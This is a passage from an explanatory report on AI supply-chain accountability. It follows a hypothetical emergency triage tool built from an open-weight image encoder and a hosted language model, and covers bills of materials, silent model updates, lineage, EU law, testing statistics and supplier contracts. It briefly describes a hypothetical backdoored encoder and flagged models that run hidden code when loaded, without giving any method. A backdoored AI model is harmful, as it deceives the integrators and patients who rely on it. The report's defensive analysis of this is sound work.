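| Triage encoder | A and C | 1.4 | 7be1…c2 | A's encoder 2.0, hash 3fa9…07 | Apache 2.0 |
| Triage language model | B and C | June 2026 | Withheld by B | B's base model 5.1 | B's commercial terms |
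| Fine-tuning photographs | C | March 2026 | c04d…9a | Records of three hospitals | Agreement with the hospitals |
| Ranking rules and cut-off | C | 3.2 | 58e0…b1 | None | C's own |
| Training images for A's encoder | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A now publishes an advisory with the hash of the compromised copy, 3fa9…07, and C's software searches for it. The triage encoder's own hash doesn't match, because fine-tuning changed the file. The match comes from the "derived from" column, where C recorded the hash of the copy it started with. If C had left this out, the search would have found nothing and C would have assumed it was safe.

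C then tests whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, and meanwhile publishes an advisory that version 3.2 is under investigation. D's software finds version 3.2 among the hospital's programs, and D decides whether to stop using the tool. If C had given D the full record, D could have checked A's advisory against it without waiting for C. If A had published the hash of the genuine file from the start, C could have noticed on the day of the download that its copy was different.

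Now suppose A's encoder is genuine, but A discovers that it often misses warning signs on dark skin. The same record would show which products contain the encoder, but advisories and the databases behind them are built for security flaws, not for failures like this one. A would probably post a note on the download page, which C would see only by chance. The patient in the triage case needed a warning about this kind of failure.

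### How complete the records are

The largest measurement so far comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They used an open-source program to generate a CycloneDX record from the public page of each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The program scores completeness out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

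| Information | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The records are therefore much more useful for identifying a model than for learning what is in it. The sample included 1,082 image classifiers, the group closest to A's encoder. About 84% of their records named a dataset, but only about 20% listed any technical limitations.

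The overall score is less reliable than these figures. Several fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were empty in every record, and it is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 pages mentioned either. Some of the empty fields have names from SPDX, although the program writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. They also studied records generated from public pages, and a supplier that wrote its own could include much more.

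Even a perfect record wouldn't show whether a model behaves safely. A matching hash proves that C has A's file, but if A trained the encoder on too few photographs of dark skin, that file still has the weakness. The G7's performance cluster covers uptime, response time and resistance to attack, but not how accuracy varies between groups of patients. An author could add such figures, but someone would have to measure them first. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers a bill of materials insufficient even for cybersecurity unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

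### Hosted models that change without notice

A record of a hosted model can become wrong when the supplier changes the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that developers can test a new version of an ordinary software component and choose when to adopt it, but they can't do this with a hosted model. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents may therefore describe a different model from the one customers are using.

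*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Some hosts return each word with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely alternatives. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from ten companies, for more than four months. They compared the average probabilities over 24 requests with those over the previous 24, and counted a change only if the difference was far outside that model's usual variation.

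They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per model per year. None was on the 19 models they reached through OpenAI itself, but two were on the four models they reached through Microsoft's Azure cloud, including one on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These numbers are small, but they give C some reason to watch the host as well as the maker. Another 34 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which made up most of the sample, so public weights don't guarantee that a host will keep serving a model in the same way.

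Nobody confirmed what had changed. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to share details, and two did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the changes may have been harmless. It costs only an estimated $0.14 per model per year, so C could run it on B's model and retest the tool after an alarm. But only 23% of the hosted models Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

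The study behind a frequently cited example of silent change compared two explicitly different versions of GPT-4, as Chauvin and colleagues note. *Test Before You Deploy* describes how the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, supposedly with no change of version. A customer who had recorded the exact version, rather than only "GPT-4", would have noticed the difference.

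Some changes are public but easy to overlook because they appear in changelogs or on pages about retired models, not in the model's responses. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8 since 8 October 2026. Google states no minimum notice period for stable versions, while Mistral states six months for generally available models. If B works like Google, C has to check B's website regularly, or C's record will list a model that no longer answers C's requests.

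### Fine-tuned models with missing ancestors

The match in the triage example depended on C having recorded where its encoder came from. On Hugging Face, a developer can name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent to name, so not all of them are missing a record.

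Families of models can also be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models, including an IBM language model with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. If IBM found a fault in the original, the makers of the latest generation would learn of it from their records only if every developer in between had named a parent, because one missing entry disconnects all the models below it from the original.

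Laufer and colleagues found that models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were derived from, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. If C copied "Apache 2.0" from the page of a fine-tuned model, it could miss a restriction that the first developer imposed.

How one model was derived from another also matters. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes cases where the parent model is recorded but the developer's changes to it are not. A compressed copy will probably keep most of its parent's faults, while a fine-tuned one may have lost some and gained others. C would want to know which it has before deciding how urgent a warning is.

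If the ancestry is missing, the weights can sometimes reveal it, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original pattern in place. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a small part of a language model's weights and compares them with those of 37 well-known base models. In a test with 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, the tool identified the right parent every time, and it made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. The test was small, and the tool can't detect that a model was trained on another model's outputs rather than built from its weights. It was also made for language models, so C would need a similar tool for image encoders.

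### Suppliers who do not know their users

A can't warn C if it doesn't know C exists. A also can't take the encoder back, because copies of open-weight models spread irreversibly, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

Bills of materials partly solve this, because the matching happens at the user's end. A only has to publish the advisory, and C's software checks for it. But this works only if C runs those checks, and there is good evidence that many developers don't.

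Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, where developers share software, for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because the file could run hidden code when loaded. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of 5,040 projects. In the recurring patterns of code that used the models, they found no sign that developers had checked where a file came from.

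Warnings also weren't passed on to most models derived from flagged ones. Developers had fine-tuned flagged models into 419 new ones, but only 43 of those were flagged. One popular model for detecting the mood of a text had 24 models derived from it, most of which had never been scanned. Only four of the 24 used a newer file format that can't contain executable code.

These figures probably overstate the danger. A model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone runs it, and the most-mentioned flagged model is one Hugging Face provides for testing software. Some unflagged descendants may also be safe. But these warnings were public and concerned security, the field with the best tools, so a note about accuracy on dark skin would be even easier to miss.

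### Duties to check, monitor and report

Two EU laws require records of this kind. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network. As CISA notes, it requires manufacturers to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. Manufacturers don't have to publish the bill, and it only has to cover top-level components, so it could comply with the law while omitting the model that a fine-tuned model was built from.

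Once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 72 of the AI Act requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance, including data from deployers, for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a patient's health.

| Duty | What triggers it | Who informs whom | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: flaws in components | The manufacturer finds a security flaw in a part | The manufacturer informs whoever makes or maintains the part | No fixed number of days | 11 December 2027 |
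| Cyber Resilience Act: reports | Attackers exploit a flaw, or a severe security incident occurs | The manufacturer informs the authorities and affected users | First warning to the authorities within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | None; monitoring is continuous | Deployers and other sources supply data to the provider | Continuous | December 2027 for uses such as triage |
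| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely link to the system | The provider informs the national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death | December 2027 for uses such as triage |

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build other companies' parts into a product, including free open-source ones. They could start by checking each part's hash and searching for known flaws. The duty to report a flaw to the part's maker is unusual and valuable, because it sends information up the supply chain. If C found a backdoor in A's encoder, A would hear about it and could warn everyone else using it.

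However, the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which includes a backdoor but not poor performance on dark skin. The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulations, which have their own safety rules. If C's tool is a medical device, C may have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. In the US, by contrast, companies seeking approval for connected medical devices have had to supply a bill of materials since 2023, and the regulator may refuse an application if the list is deficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

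The AI Act covers the patient's injury better. D has to inform C of a serious incident, and C has to report it to the authority and investigate. If the tool is a medical device, most reports of injury go through the medical-device rules instead. C's monitoring could then show that the tool misses other patients with dark skin too. But Article 73 doesn't require C to tell A, or the other companies that use A's encoder. Neither law clearly requires anyone to warn upstream suppliers or the makers of similar products about the fault that injured the patient. C could warn them voluntarily. The authority could also see the pattern if several providers named the same encoder in their reports, but only if they had recorded their components in a comparable way.

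### The Takata recall

Car makers have faced the same problem with a physical part. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbag inflators whose propellant could break down after years of heat and humidity. The inflator could then explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008. US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The US road-safety regulator has linked the defect to at least 28 deaths and 400 injuries in the country.

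When a faulty part is in several companies' vehicles, US rules require the part's maker to report the defect to the regulator. Each vehicle manufacturer must also file a report, recall its own vehicles, notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge. Takata filed its defect reports in May 2015, covering almost 34 million vehicles. There were not enough replacement parts, so later that year the regulator began to coordinate the repairs and gave priority to older cars in hot and humid regions.

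The car makers therefore had the duty to recall the cars, although the fault was Takata's. This helped owners when Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, because they could still go to the company that had made their car. The same split would suit the triage tool, because A knows which versions of its encoder are faulty and C knows which hospitals have its product.

The car makers also had much better records than C is likely to have. Takata knew which companies had bought its inflators, every car had a unique number, and public registers listed the owners. Even so, the recalls took more than a decade, and millions of cars still had their old inflators years after the owners were notified. Part of the delay came from physically replacing the inflators, and software is quicker to replace. But Takata had also given car makers false test data, for which it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, and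 records of where a part went do not help while its maker hides the defect.

Some of the first replacement inflators used the same kind of propellant as the originals, so car owners later needed a second repair. C could avoid a similar problem when replacing an encoder by checking the lineage and dataset entries to see whether the old and new encoders share an ancestor or training images.

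## What the integrator has to test

C can learn from its records and A's advisories which encoder it has and which faults others have found. But C still doesn't know how well the encoder works on photographs from a busy emergency department. A has no reason to test that, B's model handles only the notes, and hospital D receives the tool after it is finished, so C has to do most of the testing.

### What the AI Act requires for bought-in parts

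Articles 9, 10 and 15 contain the main testing duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover the whole triage tool, including parts C didn't make. For uses such as triage, they take effect in December 2027.

Article 9, on risk management, requires C to test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). C must therefore choose its pass mark before it sees the results. The Act doesn't set the mark, so C has to pick one that suits emergency triage and be able to defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

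The article covers only risks that C can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. C would have a poor argument for excluding a weakness in A's encoder on this ground, because choosing the encoder, fine-tuning it and setting the cut-off were all C's design decisions. C also has to consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include interaction with other systems. If D's record software shortens nurses' notes before they reach the tool, C should test the tool on shortened notes.

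Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom D will use the tool. It is unclear how far this applies to the images A used. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and the encoder's parameters are part of C's system, so a literal reading covers A's images. C cannot inspect or correct those images. But the article allows several data sets to meet the standard together, so C could argue that its own photographs make up for gaps in A's. The article also requires C to identify shortcomings in the data and how to address them, and C can treat an undocumented training set as one such shortcoming. C does not have this problem with the test data, because it chooses them itself.

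To test by skin tone, C needs patient photographs labelled by skin tone. These are health data and may also reveal ethnic origin, so EU law restricts their use. Under Article 4a, which replaced a paragraph of Article 10 in the 2026 amendment, C may process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The permission already applies so that companies can prepare. It also extends to makers of other models and to deployers, so A and D may run such tests, though the article doesn't require them to.

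The conditions make repeated testing difficult. C may not pass the data to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. So C couldn't send A the photographs the encoder failed on, and it might have no test set left when B next updates its model. For a permanent test set, C would do better to find another legal basis, such as the patients' explicit consent.

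Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as the tool is in use, so C can't treat a good result at launch as final. C must state the tool's accuracy in its instructions to D. Article 15 is also the only one of the three articles that mentions pre-trained components, which C must protect against tampering where appropriate.

### Dividing the tests between companies

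These articles make C responsible for the outcome but don't specify which tests A or B should run. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary rule for this. A company takes on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful about the risk, or could develop that capability. It also takes on the task if it is substantially better placed than the others in the chain.

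Makers of base models would run the tests that need direct access to the training data or the model, and identify foreseeable uses and misuses. Integrators would define the context, apply the supplier's information to it, ask for more if needed, and report serious faults back to the supplier. A company that substantially fine-tunes a model should also consider following the guidance for suppliers for the data it added. In the triage case, A would count the photographs of dark skin in its own training set, and C would count those in its fine-tuning set. Both could test how well the encoder recognises a rash on different skin tones, but only C could test the finished ranks before a hospital starts using them.

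More than one company can meet the conditions, so two may run the same test. That costs money, but it is safer than each company leaving the test to the other. Having no dermatologist on staff also wouldn't excuse C from a test if it could hire one. The rule is less helpful on how much effort is reasonable, since a company with enough money has an opportunity to develop almost any capability. Barrett and colleagues wrote mainly for the makers of the largest models, and a small publisher of free encoders may never have read the guidance.

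### A test procedure

C could proceed as follows:

1. State the intended use. C writes down who the patients are, who photographs them and with what camera, how long the notes are, and what D does with a rank. "Ranks adults and children from a phone photograph and a note of any length" is specific enough to test. "Supports triage" is not.
2. Compare this use with the conditions under which the supplier tested. If A tested its encoder on sharp, well-lit pictures from the web, its figures are weak evidence about skin photographed under hospital lighting. C lists every such difference and plans a test for it. If A published no tests, C has to cover all the conditions itself.
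3. Test each component on C's own cases. C runs A's original encoder and B's original model separately, on photographs and notes that neither has seen. It does this before fine-tuning, because it will need the results to tell an inherited fault from one it introduced.
4. Test the whole system. C runs the same cases through the finished tool, then repeats some with a blurred photograph, a two-word note or no photograph at all.
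5. Test by subgroup. C reports results separately by skin tone, age, sex and hospital. Article 9 specifically requires it to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.
6. Retest after every upstream change. This includes a new version of B's model, a move to another host and a replacement encoder. C keeps the old results so that it can compare them with the new ones.

For the whole-system test, C could adapt Neumann and Singh's list of five ways a component can affect what passes through such a chain. A component can add information, change how the model processes it, adapt to the individual user, suppress content, or alter how the result appears. C might then discover problems that accuracy tests on the encoder would miss, such as a filter that discards dark photographs as underexposed, or a screen at D that shows only the ten patients at the top of the list.

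C also needs to set some cases aside, because if it adjusts the tool until the tool passes a particular set, the score on that set will overstate how well the tool works. One good final check is a silent trial, in which the tool ranks real patients at D but staff don't see the ranks. This tests the tool on every patient who arrives, including those whose photographs are so poor that nobody would have chosen them for a test set. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions, subject to separate rules.

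### How many cases are enough

Suppose that C wants to show that the tool hardly ever makes one especially dangerous mistake, which is to put an urgent patient in its lowest category. C sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 urgent patients. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no such mistake in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, C needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

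n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

C therefore needs about 3,000 urgent cases without a single mistake. Under the approximate "rule of three", if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To allow for one mistake and still make the same claim, C needs about 4,700 cases, and to allow for two, about 6,300. It has to fix the number in advance, because a company that keeps adding cases until it passes will pass too often.

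It takes fewer cases to find a large difference between groups. Suppose that the tool recognises 90% of urgent patients with light skin but only 80% of those with dark skin. C wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With two groups of equal size, each needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

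The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. C therefore needs about 200 urgent cases per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting smaller differences requires many more cases.

Now suppose C collects 3,000 urgent cases from hospitals where 5% of patients have dark skin. Only 150 of the cases show dark skin.

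| What C wants to establish | Urgent cases needed | What C's 3,000 cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous mistake is rarer than 1 in 1,000 among all patients | About 3,000 without a mistake | Just enough, if there are no mistakes |
| The same among patients with dark skin | About 3,000 with dark skin, without a mistake | 150 cases without a mistake show only that the rate is below about 2% |
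| Whether the tool recognises 10 percentage points fewer urgent patients with dark skin | About 200 in each group | At least an 85% chance of detecting the difference |
| Whether it recognises 5 points fewer | About 680 in each group | A 50% chance at best |

The set is better at detecting the ten-point difference than the figure of 200 suggests, because that figure assumes groups of equal size and C has 2,850 other patients for comparison. But C has to look at the groups separately, because the overall score would be 89.5%, almost the same as the 90% for patients with light skin.

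Rare mistakes are a bigger problem. If the tool put 1 in 100 urgent patients with dark skin in the lowest category, which is ten times C's limit, C would still have a 22% chance of seeing no such mistake in 150 cases. To show that the limit holds for these patients too, C would have to collect 60,000 urgent cases from the same hospitals, or find hospitals that treat more people with dark skin. Using other hospitals is clearly cheaper, but C would have to check that they use similar cameras and see similar illnesses.

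These calculations assume independent cases. Five photographs of one patient provide little more information than one, so C should count patients rather than photographs. The calculations also assume that C knows which patients were urgent, and doctors sometimes disagree about that. If C makes ten independent comparisons between pairs of groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. C can lower the threshold for each comparison to 0.5%, but then needs about 330 cases per group instead of 200.

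C should give D a range along with the score, because finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the groups fare equally well. If the tool recognises 120 of the 150 urgent patients with dark skin, the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 86%.

Retesting after an update can take fewer cases, because C can run the same cases through both versions and count the results that change. Suppose again that the share of recognised patients falls from 90% to 80%. If the new version loses 10% of the cases and gains none, about 80 cases are enough to detect the fall with the same power. If it loses 15% and gains 5%, C needs about 155. C can make this comparison even after B has withdrawn the old version, if C stored the old result for each case.

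### How other industries test someone else's part

Banks, device makers and car makers have long bought parts whose inner workings they can't fully examine. The rules and standards they follow differ in how much the supplier has to provide, but the buyer always has to do its own checks.

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that set out their approach to vendor models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as sound practice for a bank to validate a vendor's model, or have an outside party do so, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with what happens. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. C's fine-tuning is a customisation.

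The new guidance puts less pressure on vendors. SR 11-7 told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had developed their models, and expected vendors to provide test results. The 2026 text does neither. It is also not enforceable, and the supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank built a product like C's, the guidance would cover A's encoder but not B's language model. The OCC, another of the supervisors, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the supervisors planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

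Medical-device makers are closer to C's situation. The US FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) recommends what a manufacturer submits to the agency when its device contains general-purpose software that someone else controls. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device's safety. It should explain why the software suits the device, describe the software's limitations, and submit both the developer's tests and its own tests of the software for this use. If a failure could probably cause death or serious injury, it should also show that the developer's methods were adequate. C might not be able to show this for an encoder it downloaded from a company it has never spoken to.

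The FDA also recommends that a device check that it has the right software version, ideally at start-up, and, if it doesn't, warn the operator and shut down safely. C could do this for the encoder by checking its hash, but not for B's hosted model, which may change without notice.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for parts that the manufacturer didn't develop for medical use or for which it lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer has to specify what it needs from such a part and review the developer's published list of faults. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that the standard's second edition entered its final draft stage in May 2026 and should be published between late 2026 and mid-2027.

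The new edition will explicitly cover health software that contains AI. However, according to *Medical device software*, the British standards body BSI's page on the draft, the scope excludes data quality, validation of AI's "emergent characteristics", and validation of the final product. C could follow the standard completely without testing whether the tool misses patients with dark skin, so it would need other standards for that.

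In the car industry, a chip maker often designs a chip before any car maker has chosen it. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, for instance that another device will cut the power within ten milliseconds if the chip reports a fault, and designs the chip accordingly. The car maker then has to check each assumption against the actual car. If one is wrong, the companies have to change the chip or the car, or show that the mismatch is harmless.

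This approach suits A and C better than the banking or medical one, because A doesn't have to foresee emergency triage. A could state that it assumes sharp photographs of at least a certain size, a range of skin tones like the one in its test set, and a person who reviews every result. C would compare each assumption with conditions at D and might find that no one reviews every result at night, when one nurse covers the whole department.

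The method is weaker for trained models. A chip maker can express most of its assumptions as voltages, temperatures and times, but A may not know which features of a photograph its encoder depends on, so it can't list them all. If A never noticed that nearly all its images show light skin, it won't list that as an assumption. C would therefore still have to test the encoder on its own patients, even if every stated assumption proved correct.

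### Checking whether a model was lawfully made

A model that performs well can still cause legal trouble if its maker unlawfully trained it on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant. If a model meets this test and its use involves no other personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to that use. C's tool processes patients' data, so the regulation applies to that processing whether or not the model is anonymous. If the model is anonymous, though, unlawful training should not by itself make the later processing unlawful.

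If the model isn't anonymous, a company that deploys it should carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. The Board mentions considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough when the risks to people are greater. Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data has this duty. That is probably C when it fine-tunes the encoder for its own product, and D when it uses the tool on patients.

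C could ask A where it got its images, look for decisions against A, and keep a record of the answers for D. It should do this before building on the encoder, because authorities can order a developer to delete a model if lesser measures aren't enough. The Opinion leaves open how much more C must do if A doesn't reply. Testing the encoder's accuracy won't show whether A trained it lawfully, because lawful and unlawful training may produce identical results. C could get some evidence on whether the encoder is anonymous by trying to extract training images, but this requires specialist skills, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a better one would fail too.

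### Whether small integrators can do all this

C's duties concern the tool's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, so it doesn't have to find out whether B's model writes good poetry or helps people make weapons. A common objection is that a company with ten employees can't test a model that took a large laboratory months to build, but this assumes that the company has to test everything the model can do.

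Most of the cost of testing the triage tool depends little on the size of the models. If two doctors each spend five minutes judging the urgency of each of 3,000 cases, they need 500 hours in total, whether B's model has one billion parameters or a trillion. A small company could pay for those hours, although they would be expensive, but it could not collect 60,000 urgent cases.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires C to have a quality management system, including written test procedures, in proportion to the size of the company. A small company may therefore have simpler paperwork, but it must still maintain the degree of rigour needed for the tool to comply, since patients need the same protection whatever the size of their hospital's software supplier.

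Integrators could reduce the cost of testing by sharing tests. If five companies use A's encoder on skin photographs, they could jointly pay for one large set of cases with enough dark-skinned patients instead of five small ones. A hospital could hold the photographs, run each company's software on them, and release only the results. This would avoid some of the difficulty with Article 4a's ban on passing data to other parties. C could use shared results for the original encoder to judge whether it is worth building on. Those results wouldn't cover C's fine-tuned version or its cut-off, so C would still have to test the finished tool.

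Access from the supplier helps most with updates. If B offers a new version alongside the old one for a month, C can run both on its stored cases before it switches. C can ask for this overlap in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Access is much less useful to a company that has no suitable test cases. Even if B let C send unlimited requests, C would still need photographs of urgent patients to test with.

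An independent laboratory could provide the clinicians and the large collection of cases that small companies lack, and could test many triage tools. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, providers may use certified outside services to check their data. The Federal Reserve likewise accepts outside validation, but expects the bank to oversee the work and integrate it into its own risk management. C should do the same, and should have the laboratory test the finished tool as well as the models inside it. If C chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has a conflict of interest, since being lenient may bring it more business. Hospitals could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator themselves.

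A company that can't get enough evidence in any of these ways can narrow the intended use. C could limit the tool to adults, or to cameras it has tested. It can't sensibly exclude patients with dark skin, because an emergency department has to treat everyone who comes in. The tool might still be an improvement for these patients, since nurses also miss urgent cases, but C could only show this by comparing the tool with nurses on more patients with dark skin than it has data for.

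## Dividing duties by contract

Some risk remains however carefully C tests its tool, and C's contracts determine how much of the resulting cost it can pass to others. B and C can agree on what C may use the model for, what B promises about it, what each must tell the other, and which of them ultimately bears a loss. But their contract can't take away the rights of the patient, who isn't a party to it, or release either of them from statutory duties.

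C can therefore promise to reimburse B if the patient sues B, but the promise doesn't prevent the lawsuit and is worth only as much as C can pay. A contract also can't make a model better, though promising that its model handles short nursing notes well gives B a reason to check before signing.

### What suppliers' published terms provide

The table below compares the terms of two large suppliers with a common open-weight licence. It draws on OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025) and *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (June 2025) and *Usage Policy* (November 2026), and the Apache License 2.0 (2004). ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, lists a newer version of OpenAI's agreement, dated 1 January 2026, but the clauses it quotes match the older text. Anthropic's commercial terms were still current in October 2026.

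An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical use | Services "not intended" for diagnosis or treatment | Triage allowed if a qualified person reviews the result and the patient knows about the AI | No restriction |
| Promise about quality | Services will match their documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
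| Limit on the supplier's liability | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Fees from the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | No liability unless the law or a written agreement requires it |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its applications, its content or forbidden uses | Claims related to its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims against the licensor that result from a warranty the customer gave |
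| Changes to the model | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No clause in the commercial terms | The customer's copy stays the same |
| Audits | A copy of a security audit once a year | No clause in the commercial terms | None |
| Power to cut off access | For breaches, legal reasons and security emergencies | For suspected breaches, attacks, legal reasons and large cost increases | None |

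C first has to find out whether it may build the tool. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited use "in clinical practice" in April 2025, and a later summary by ConductAtlas describes a similar ban. OpenAI's less strict wording makes customers responsible for following the law in any medical use, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't ban medical use altogether. Anthropic lists triage as a high-risk use and allows it under certain conditions.

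These rules can change after C has built its product. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to cover AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, which is much less than C would need to switch models and repeat its tests.

The promises about quality wouldn't help C much either. In many places, the law would otherwise imply some promises, for example that a product suits a purpose the buyer told the seller about. Both suppliers exclude these and make the customer responsible for checking whether the outputs suit its use. OpenAI's one promise covers only what is in its documentation. If the documentation gives no error rate for short nursing notes, a high rate wouldn't break that promise. C would need to get a measured rate written into the contract.

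### Who covers whose losses

Suppose C paid B €60,000 over the past year. Hospital D pays the injured patient €2 million and recovers the money from C. C then shows that a fault in B's model caused the injury. Under a 12-month fee cap, C could recover at most €60,000, or 3% of its loss. If C had launched the tool only two months before and paid B €10,000, the cap would be €10,000. C might recover nothing, because both agreements also exclude indirect losses and B could argue that C's payment to the hospital is one.

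Now suppose the patient sues B directly. If B uses OpenAI's May 2025 terms, C has to cover B's costs and any damages, because the claim relates to C's application. The fee cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so C could owe the full €2 million. The indemnity clause has no exception for cases where B's model was at fault. Some courts may refuse to enforce such a clause in full, but C would have to argue that they should.

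Anthropic's version is narrower because it doesn't cover every claim about the customer's application. But it does cover claims "related to" the customer's inputs, which for the triage tool are the nurses' notes. A supplier could argue that a claim about a wrong rank relates to the note that led to it. The clause is probably better read as covering only claims about the data themselves, such as a privacy violation, but C should ask for that in writing.

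The suppliers' indemnities don't help in the patient's case, because they cover only intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that a model copied someone's text. Even for those claims, C's protection is doubtful. OpenAI's indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer modified them or combined them with another company's products, and C combines B's outputs with the scores from A's encoder. Anthropic has a similar exclusion, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. A customer also has to check which models an indemnity covers. A list from Google (2026) included its Gemini models only in their generally available versions, not in preview.

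C gets even less from A, though it paid A nothing. Apache 2.0 lets C offer hospitals a warranty for the encoder, but only on its own behalf. If the warranty leads someone to sue A, C has to cover A's losses.

### Changes, records and audits

After OpenAI notifies customers of reduced functionality, they have five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, and must give 30 days' notice if they end it. C could hardly rerun its tests in that time. An update could also make the ranks worse without removing any function, and it isn't clear that this would count as reduced functionality. If it didn't, OpenAI would have no duty under this clause to tell C.

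Neither agreement gives a customer the right to see the supplier's records after an accident. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let Anthropic keep and review inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", but for its own safety review. For other models on Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic doesn't have access to the customer's inputs and outputs. C therefore has to keep its own copy of each request and answer. It should also save its data before ending a contract. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, so a company that cancelled its account after an injury could lose evidence.

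The yearly audit report that OpenAI provides covers security, so C couldn't learn anything about accuracy from it. The report is also confidential, so C can't share it with the hospital without permission.

### Passing terms along the chain

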